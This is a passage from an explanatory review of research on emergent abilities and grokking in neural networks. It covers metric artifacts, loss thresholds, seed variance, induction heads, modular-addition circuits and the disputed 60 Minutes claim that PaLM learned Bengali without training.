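The Word in Context result shows how a sudden gain can overturn a reasonable explanation of failure. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test at any size. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM kept the same general design and succeeded at 540 billion parameters.

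Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection to their claim, that a scoring rule with no partial credit could make gradual improvement look like a jump. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought the scoring rule was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where no answer is partly correct.

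### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), turned this objection into a quantitative argument. Because the loss per token, ℓ, falls smoothly as models grow, the probability that a model gives to the correct token, p = e^(−ℓ), rises smoothly too. Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times:

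accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, the results are as follows.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers that are entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the model gets four more tokens right out of ten, but its score rises about 350-fold. The formula also implies that longer answers will seem to emerge later. Accuracy equals e^(−Lℓ), so it reaches 37% when the loss per token falls to 1/L, which is lower for longer answers. This fits the GPT-3 results, in which sums with more digits needed the larger model. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

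Tests with few questions and a shortage of large models can make the jump look even sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so it will seem to lack the ability altogether. The GPT-3 models that outsiders could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. With no model between the last two, a graph cannot show whether performance improved gradually across that 26-fold gap in size.

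Schaeffer and colleagues gave models of different sizes two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Under exact-match scoring, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped abruptly as models got larger. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, and performance improved smoothly with size. Since the outputs were identical, only the scoring could account for the difference. When the researchers kept exact-match scoring but added more questions, even the smaller models scored above chance.

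For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives one point only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests used those metrics. They had stronger evidence from LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs were public. When they took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities the model gives to the options, the jumps disappeared.

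They also produced jumps on purpose in vision models, where, as far as they knew, nobody had reported abrupt new abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed suddenly to acquire the ability to reconstruct images. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved steadily with size when scored one character at a time, but abruptly when they had to get every character in a sequence right. A third kind of network showed the same effect on handwritten digits.

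These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but they can't show that this explains every jump in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, his university's institute for human-centred AI, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

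A smooth metric is also not always the right one. If only nine of the ten digits in an account number are correct, a bank transfer goes to the wrong account. For someone who needs complete answers, the rise from 0.1% to 35% is a real change in what the model is good for, even if nothing abrupt happened inside it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* likewise treats the dispute as partly about what counts as mastering a task. But a smooth metric may make such a change predictable. A developer who has measured how p rises with model size on a particular task can calculate roughly the size at which p^L will start to rise sharply.

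### A threshold that a smoother metric did not remove

Some scientists told Quanta Magazine that the critique had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Du, Zeng and colleagues provided evidence for this view in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size, which is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. For example, LLaMA-13B outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because its developers had trained it on more and better-filtered text.

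Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight datasets, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, the models scored no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then gradually improved. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems.

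To test the metric explanation, Du and colleagues rescored the two exam datasets by the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This measure is continuous, and it too stayed flat until the loss was near 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this did not reflect a gain in ability. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better) if it always gives one option a probability of 1, and 0.75 if it gives each option a probability of one quarter. It can therefore halve its score just by becoming less confident. This effect might have contributed to the smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA, although Du's group did not test LaMDA.

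A threshold in the loss also explains why jumps appear at a particular size, and why the size differs between model families. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a model with N parameters approximately follows

loss(N) = E + (A/N)^α

where E is the part of the loss that a larger model cannot remove, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. The loss reaches 2.2 when N = A/(2.2 − E)^(1/α), and all smaller models will seem to lack the ability. With more text, the loss gets there at a smaller size. On this basis Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss.

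For exam questions, this is good evidence that accuracy scoring did not create the change. It is less conclusive for the word problems, which Du's group scored by exact match. Performance climbs gradually beyond the threshold rather than leaping, but the rise was unpredictable in that the flat part of the curve does not show where it will begin. The change also remains unexplained. Du and colleagues suggest that the four datasets are harder, but that does not explain why the threshold is nearly the same for history exams and arithmetic. The figure of 2.2 cannot be applied to other models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens.

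*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also responds to the metric explanation. It reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary growth, changed abruptly at the same time. The agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a change in vocabulary would probably change word length too.

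### In-context learning and induction heads

Many jumps could also come from in-context learning, which is a model's use of examples or instructions in its prompt to perform a task without any change to its parameters. Wei and colleagues tested most abilities with few-shot prompts, so if larger models are better at using such prompts, dozens of unrelated abilities will seem to appear together. Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, conclude that "purported emergent abilities are not truly emergent" and result from a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge.

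Some of the 2022 data fit this account. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion, though another group soon got the benefit with smaller models of a different design. If Lu and colleagues are right, the jumps are largely a matter of elicitation, because a general skill in using the prompt improves with size and the tests count that skill many times.

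Du and colleagues used few-shot prompts for the exams, but they also used them for general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, and performance on those two kinds of test rose steadily from the start. This suggests that something besides the prompt also held the models back on the exams and word problems.

Attributing the jumps to in-context learning also leaves in-context learning itself to explain. The best-understood part of it is a mechanism that Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, the induction head. This is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains the word "attention", which the model reads as the two tokens "atten" and "tion", and "atten" later appears again. The model can predict "tion" in two steps:

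1. In an early layer, a previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it. The position of "tion" now carries the information that "atten" preceded it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "atten" searches for a position that "atten" preceded. It finds "tion" and raises the probability of "tion" as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in training, because it depends on matching tokens and not on what they mean. The second step uses the result of the first, so a transformer with only one layer cannot do it this way. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form within a short period of training, during which the model's in-context learning improves sharply. This is an abrupt change with a known mechanism. But completing a repeated word is much simpler than solving an exam question from a few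 examples, so an explanation of the first does not necessarily explain the second.

### Success that depends on the random seed

Studies of scale usually train only one model of each size, because training is expensive. But two runs can end differently even if they differ only in the random seed, a number that determines a network's initial parameters and often the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to find out how much the seed matters.

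In one experiment, researchers trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task easier, they had the networks write the answer backwards and use markers to keep track of the digits. They trained 200 networks of each size, each from a different random seed. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some networks handling the longer sums well and the others doing badly. As size increased, the share of successful runs grew gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

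Suppose many laboratories each train one model at each of four sizes, and the chance that a model succeeds at a task is, to invent some numbers, 10%, 40%, 70% and 95%. About 75% of the laboratories would see failures up to some size and successes from then on, which would look like an emergent ability. But they would disagree about where it emerged. The most likely place, between the second and third sizes, would appear in only 36% of laboratories, and the chance of success rises by 30 percentage points there, the same as between the first and second sizes.

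Zhao and colleagues found one abrupt change in the pattern across seeds. Single-layer networks were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on, but never handled longer ones. Once the networks had three layers, a cluster of successful runs appeared. The ability therefore required a minimum size, but that size was smaller than the one at which most runs succeeded. A researcher with one run per size would probably overestimate this minimum.

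The researchers tested whether exact-match scoring had produced the two clusters by replacing it with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. The clusters remained, which contradicts the view that a better metric will always reveal smooth progress. The result also shows a limit of the p^L calculation, which describes how one model gradually improves but doesn't explain why otherwise identical models would form two groups.

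They also tested a real language model, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Training it from scratch 80 times would have taken too much compute, so they reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values and continued its training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 resulting models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or above, and above 20%, they all scored about 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reliably reached that level with a 10% share. The smaller model's split also appeared in its loss on MMLU, but not in its ordinary training loss.

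Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The models in the cluster near zero had not learned to answer with a valid option, so the clusters differed mostly in answer format, not knowledge. Zhao and colleagues say that format drives the emergent trend on this benchmark. A jump on MMLU can therefore be real, and persist under a continuous metric, yet be less interesting than it looks. But format alone does not easily explain what Du's group found, because their reading-comprehension test used a similar format and showed no threshold.

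A grammar experiment gives a clearer case of models that learn different things. The networks had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted two rules. In "the unicorn that does sing doesn't move", the correct rule moves "doesn't" to the front because it belongs to the main clause, while a superficial rule moves "does" because it comes first. When the training mixture mostly favoured the correct rule, three-layer networks averaged about 70% on sentences that distinguish the two rules. Six-layer networks applied one rule more consistently, but it was not always the correct one. Most scored 100%, but a few scored 0% because they had learned the superficial rule.

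### Copying attention patterns into an earlier model

If chance decides when a network acquires an ability, something inside it must change at that moment. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for that change in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints, or copies saved throughout training. They compared 50 training runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

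Their tasks were simple. In one, the prompt gave a string of digits and then repeated it without the last digit, which the model had to supply. The others were completing a repeated word, continuing a pattern such as a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence received something. The researchers counted an ability as present from the first checkpoint at which the model gave the correct token the highest probability. On the digit task, some of the smaller models never met this criterion. All ten models at each of the two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, did, but at very different points in training. Larger models succeeded earlier on average.

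The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next. Because this is a continuous measure, a pass-or-fail metric did not create the jump. Baherwani and colleagues suspected that the cause lay in the attention patterns, meaning the amounts of attention that each head gives to each earlier position. They tested this by intervening:

1. They ran the prompt through the checkpoint that had just acquired the ability and recorded every head's attention pattern.
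2. They ran the same prompt through the previous checkpoint, which lacked the ability, and replaced one head's pattern with the later one. They repeated this for each head and noted how much the probability of the correct token rose.
3. They took the 16 heads with the largest effect and replaced all their patterns at once, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged.

The earlier model could now do most of what the later one could. On the digit task, the model needed both a head that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the digit to be copied. The earlier model must already have had most of the other machinery for the task, and lacked only the ability to attend to the right tokens. This intervention is much stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing.

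To study why some patterns are hard to find, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks with a known correct pattern. In one task, each output bit depended on 3 out of 16 input bits. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped whenever the network found the inputs for another output bit. When the researchers nudged the network's attention towards the correct inputs, it learned almost immediately. The search was harder with longer inputs and easier with more attention heads. The researchers think more heads help because each head searches separately, so the network has more chances to find the pattern. If so, this would help explain why larger models acquire abilities sooner.

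The result also explains how loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear suddenly. A model may learn thousands of small skills, each abruptly and at a different time. The average loss would still fall smoothly, just as a city's electricity use changes gradually although each light is either on or off. Eric Michaud and colleagues had proposed this explanation in 2023, and the Pythia experiments support it for a few skills.

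The experiment has important limits. The method brought out the ability only one checkpoint early, which for most of training is 1,000 steps out of 143,000, and nobody knows how much further back it would work. The researchers used a single prompt for each task and chose the 16 heads by their effect on that prompt, which favours a large result. Across different prompts for the same task, the sets of important heads overlapped more than chance would predict, but far from completely. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were elementary. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to larger models or more sophisticated abilities. They also studied abilities that appear suddenly during training, whereas Wei and colleagues made their claim about abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger. The two are linked because, at any fixed amount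 of training, a larger model is more likely to have found the pattern.

### Explaining a jump and forecasting one

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell set a higher standard for calling an ability emergent than an unexpected rise on a graph. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a few higher-level variables can stand in for a vast number of lower-level details. For example, an engineer can predict how a gas will behave from its temperature and pressure without following any of its molecules. By this standard, to claim that a language model has an emergent ability, researchers would have to find such variables in the model and show that they describe its behaviour.

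Induction heads partly meet this standard. "Find the last time this token occurred and copy what followed" is a short description of a mechanism that involves a great many parameters, and it supports predictions, such as the failure of one-layer networks. The threshold that Du and colleagues found, a loss of 2.2, does not meet the standard. Developers can use it to predict when performance on exam questions will begin to rise in that family of models, but not to work out what the models have started to do differently.

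Researchers who know the mechanism may also be able to forecast when an ability will appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds and recorded when each formed a previous-token head, the component that induction heads depend on. The networks later acquired induction in almost exactly the order in which they had formed this head (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the time the ability took to appear. The ordinary training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only about 50 steps' notice, so it mostly reflected the jump as it happened.

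Howe also trained networks that could not learn induction, either because they had only one layer or because their training text contained no repetition. None of these 15 networks set off the alarm. Howe then fixed the rule before applying it to new networks with a different width or a different artificial language. The forecast intervals contained the actual time in 19 of 20 cases.

Howe's further tests exposed two weaknesses. In a language where knowing the previous token was useful for other reasons, the warning appeared in all ten networks that could never acquire induction. Howe repaired the rule by also requiring an early sign of the ability in the network's behaviour. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, more than doubled the delay between warning and event, so a fixed forecast of 975 steps could not hold in general. The replacement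 forecast, that the event will come at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the warning, was right for all five networks in a new test, but it is not very precise. After a warning at step 5,500, the interval runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, which is not much narrower than the range from step 5,650 to step 7,400 that covered the events in all 30 original networks.

The preprint also deserves caution because it has one author and concerns one ability in very small models, and because Howe recorded the predictions in a personal public repository, not with an independent registry. In the larger public Pythia models, all five runs that Howe examined acquired induction between the same two checkpoints, but these are nearly 500 steps apart, so the timing could have differed considerably between runs.

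Even if other researchers confirm the result, it applies to an ability whose mechanism was already known. Howe points out that most of the capabilities that worry developers have no known precursor to watch for. Developers also train a frontier model only once, so they have no otherwise identical models from which to learn how long the warning lasts or how often it is false.

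## Networks that generalise long after memorising

Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, researchers at OpenAI, discovered one of the best-explained capability gains while testing how many sums a language model had to see before it could add any two numbers. According to MIT Technology Review, their models memorised the examples and failed on new ones. The pair then accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours. When they came back, the models could solve sums they had never seen.

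### Late success on a table of sums

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) studied the accident experimentally. They wrote out complete tables for operations on a small set of numbers, hid part of each table, and trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on the rest. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around at 97 as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show the number's digits or that 5 comes before 6.

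The network was trained on half of the table and tested on the other half. Within 1,000 steps it got nearly every training example right. Its accuracy on the test half stayed close to chance, about 1%, until roughly step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues called this delayed success grokking.

The loss on the held-out half of the data rose from about step 100 to step 100,000. This normally means that a network is fitting quirks of its training examples, and most researchers would have judged the run a failure and stopped it. Hattie Zhou, an AI researcher who was not involved in the work, asked MIT Technology Review, "Can we ever be confident that models have stopped learning?"

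Contamination is easy to rule out because the researchers generated the whole table and knew which entries the network had seen. The obvious shortcut, that a + b equals b + a, doesn't work for division. Even for addition, a network trained on 30% of the table could use this shortcut on only about 30% of the hidden entries.

The delay was longer when the network had less training data. In a table of ways to combine rearrangements of five objects, with 25% to 30% of the entries available for training, removing one percentage point of the entries raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much more data, accuracy on the training and hidden entries rose together. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other adjustments. However, the network never learned x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the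 allotted training, even with 95% of the table.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network gets its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these early and generalised after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples. From its parameters and internal values, they inferred the following procedure:

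1. The network turns each number into an angle. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far round the circle each step of one goes.
2. It adds the two angles with the trigonometric identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
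3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

A clock face, with 12 in place of 113 and k = 1, is small enough to check by hand. To add 9 and 5, we start with their positions, 270° and 150°. Their coordinates (cosine first) are (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5). The identities give a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 60°, the position of 2. In the read-out, candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The answer is 2, which is correct because 14 wraps around to 2.

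With 113 numbers, one circle barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong one, which scores 0.998. The network therefore used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each with its own circle, and added up the scores. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so if all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

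Nanda and colleagues tested the account by ablation, removing part of a network's computation and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. They also replaced the values of 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with trigonometric formulas, and the accuracy did not change. When they removed the ten directions that carry the five sines and cosines to the output layer, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

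These interventions are the kind of evidence a mechanistic explanation needs, and they leave little doubt that the network computes its answers from the five circles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". That description is fair if understanding means having a rule that covers every case in the table, but the network cannot add modulo 114, because it has no symbol for the extra number.

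### Gradual change beneath the jump

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They devised two progress measures, quantities that change steadily before a sudden change in performance and are causally linked to it. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, so it measures how well the rotation method would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed, so it measures how much the network can still do from memory.

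| Phase | Epochs | Loss on hidden sums | Progress measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Excluded loss falls; restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High and flat | Excluded loss rises; restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Excluded loss levels off; restricted loss keeps falling |

For about 8,000 epochs, test performance showed no sign that the network was moving from memorisation to a general method based on rotation. Performance rose suddenly during the cleanup phase, when the rotation method was already in place. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised solution had until then added noise that drowned out the general one. During cleanup, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, because the rotation method needs smaller parameters.

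The measures show the gradual change only in hindsight, because a researcher has to know which frequencies the finished network will use. Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come. Howe later tried to forecast it using 466 grokking runs. In networks that classify handwritten digits, the best forecaster gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay. But alarm thresholds fitted to one task, digits or arithmetic, did not work for the other. In one set of arithmetic runs, some networks formed the right internal structure but still failed to generalise, and no forecaster could keep false alarms down to 5%.

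### The dispute over how the angles combine

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called Nanda's procedure for adding the angles the Clock and reported a second procedure, the Pizza, in a network whose attention was fixed. A Pizza network takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the circle. For 9 and 5 on a clock face, the midpoint lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2. This method avoids multiplying the coordinates, which is difficult without adjustable attention. But it fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction.

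This weakness made it possible to tell the two procedures apart. Only a Pizza network should be less confident when its two inputs are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in the network with fixed attention. For each of its main circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the output scores, against 75% for the Clock formula. The network with ordinary attention behaved more like a Clock. Nanda's ablations could not have shown which procedure a network used, because both formulas use the same frequencies in the read-out and removing those would ruin either.

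In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong's group had published. In both, the values entering the first layer of units after attention formed a filled disc, as halfway points would, rather than the bare circle that the Clock requires. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The same group's earlier paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), describes both procedures as versions of one strategy. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network outputs the one that all the sets share. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number below 12 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4.

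*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) supports the original account. It applied Zhong's test of whether confidence depends on the distance between the inputs to networks that had learned to add modulo 31 under several different training rules. Every network scored at least 0.976, compared with 0.17 for Zhong's Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. The two findings may be compatible, because one concerns the first layer and the other the final output. A network could begin with halfway points and correct for distance later.

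The dispute concerns the second step of the procedure and does not affect the circles or the use of several frequencies. It shows that ablations can confirm the broad outline of a mechanism while leaving an important step unresolved. Extending the account to other tasks was riskier. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed a generalised version for other operations, including combining rearrangements, but McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained under identical conditions and found a different method.

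*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also helps explain why a network ends up with particular frequencies. It analyses networks without attention and shows that frequencies compete within each unit. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the unit's input and output wins, so the random initial parameters determine which one it is. Each unit gives a noisy signal, and the errors cancel when the network adds up many units.

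### Removing the delay

Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that grokking matters in practice, and value such oddities mainly as tests of broad theories. They note that it usually occurs on small algorithmic datasets, that it weakens as the data grow, and that attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed. They also cite Kumar and colleagues, who attribute much of its striking appearance to measuring performance by accuracy. The choice of metric cannot fully explain the grokking in Nanda's network, because the loss on hidden sums also fell abruptly.

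Experiments that produce or remove the delay support their doubts. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on algorithmic data. But as Jeffares and van der Schaar point out, they had to start the networks with parameters far larger than usual to produce it. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking even in linear regression, and induced it on algorithmic data by adding irrelevant inputs. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), grokking weakened as the number of terms in the sum rose from two to five.

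In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) removed the delay before generalisation in modular addition just by changing how they wrote the numbers. The usual format gives each number its own input, which makes memorising easy. When they used random 14-bit codes instead, accuracy rose together on the training sums and the sums held back for testing.

"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" also explains what happens during the delay before a network generalises. Once the network gets every training example right, it can reduce its loss without changing any answer by scaling up all its output scores by the same factor. Training then mostly makes the scores larger. Eventually the correct score is so much larger than the others that rounding removes their contribution to the loss. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about one ten-millionth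 to 1 leaves exactly 1. The computed loss becomes zero, the correct answer no longer produces any correction, and learning stalls.

Prieto and colleagues tested each part of this explanation separately. When they replaced the function that turns scores into probabilities with one that grows more slowly, networks that had only memorised went on to generalise without weight decay. They then removed the part of each update that only scales the parameters. With this change, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% accuracy on hidden examples within 400 steps, with no initial period of memorising.

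Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar regularisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit, in which weight decay favours the more efficient one. That may describe many runs, but networks can generalise without their parameters shrinking, because the parameters grew substantially in Prieto's experiments while the networks generalised. The original run on division modulo 97 had no weight decay either. Prieto argues that weight decay usually helps because it counteracts the useless scaling.

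The experimental setup largely explains the delay, but not the network's ability to generalise. A network that learns subtraction in 400 steps still has to find a rule that covers pairs it hasn't seen. This makes grokking hard to classify as either an artefact or a discovery.

Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves list benefits from research on this delayed generalisation. It drew attention to how a network's internal features change after its training accuracy has stopped improving, and it led Prieto's group to a numerically more stable training method. In related work, Murty and colleagues found that performance on data unlike the training examples can keep improving after ordinary test performance has levelled off, and Humayun and colleagues found the same for resistance to inputs altered to fool the network. Someone who stops training when one score levels off may therefore miss later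 improvement on another.

### The search for grokking in language models

*Agentic Large Language Models* presents grokking as a possible response to the shortage of good training text, since longer training might make up for missing data. It did in Power's experiments, but those used tables that follow an exact rule, and the training time needed rose steeply as the amount of data fell. Language models also usually go through their training text only about once, whereas Power's small networks went through the same examples thousands of times.

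Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for the effect in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They had to change the definition, and counted a training text as memorised once its loss stayed low. To measure generalisation, they fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and then scored it on benchmarks in mathematics, coding and question answering. When they matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions, success on the questions came well after the loss on the texts had levelled off. They call this local grokking, and found no one delayed leap shared by most of the data.

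Li and colleagues' evidence that the model generalised long after memorising is weak. They grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them consistently correctly, and this grouping partly produces the rise in each curve at about that point. They matched texts to questions by similarity, which does not show that memorising the texts led to the later success. With only ten checkpoints, a gradual improvement can also look sudden.

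OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Li and colleagues found that after the loss had levelled off, the routes for different texts became more alike, and that this correlated with benchmark results. That could be useful for monitoring training, whether or not the process counts as grokking. Showing that the shared routes cause the improvement would require an intervention, such as disrupting them.

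*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Feucht and colleagues found the circles in Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model with 8 billion parameters. The model uses one addition mechanism for months, weekdays, times of day and similar tasks, built from circles on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. As in the small networks, each computation is ambiguous alone, so the model combines them to identify the answer. Researchers who had studied only the toy problem would have known what to look for, although finding circles in a finished model does not show that it acquired them late or suddenly.

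## Translation into languages a model was said not to know

On 16 April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google language model had picked up Bengali although nobody had trained it to. Google's paper about the model showed that the training data included Bengali. This refutes the broadcast's claim, but it doesn't explain how the model learned to translate when nobody had set out to make it a translator.

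### What CBS and Google said

The transcript of CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023) shows that the false statement came from the correspondent, Scott Pelley. He said in his narration that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills nobody expected, and gave the example of a Google program that had adapted on its own to prompts in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that after very little prompting in Bengali "it can now translate all of Bengali". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, added that people in the field call one aspect of such systems a black box. Neither man said on air that the model had no training in Bengali, and neither contradicted Pelley, though they may not have heard his narration before the broadcast.

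The claim grew as it spread. According to Fox News, *60 Minutes* tweeted that the program spoke a foreign language "it was never trained to know". The Business Standard's *Google AI teaches itself Bangla* attributed Pelley's sentence to Pichai. Later that week, Virtualization Review's *'Emergent Abilities'* said Google's engineers were surprised to find their model "had taught itself a new language".

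By then Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had once co-led Google's AI ethics team, had checked the claim. In her first tweet, on 17 April, she said it appeared to be a lie. She thought it was about Google's chatbot Bard, but CBS told The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM, the language model behind Bard. According to the 2022 paper that introduced PaLM, Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data, and the datasheet lists roughly 194 million Bengali tokens. BuzzFeed News quoted Mitchell's explanation that a model trained on Bengali and prompted in Bengali will easily slide into what it knows of the language.

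Google spokesman Jason Post replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said Google had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, and that the model had learned to translate and answer questions on its own. He called these abilities emergent, in the loose sense that nobody had explicitly trained the model for them. This claim is much weaker than Pelley's and could well be true. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, also objected to Manyika's remark. She asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. The broadcast included no answer to either question.

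Anyone could have checked Pelley's claim against a table that had been public for about a year. When Pichai demonstrated PaLM at Google's developer conference in 2022, he said it "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations. Only someone with access to the training text could test this claim. Rogers and Luccioni would put the burden of proof on Google, which made the claim and had the data.

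### How much text 0.026% is

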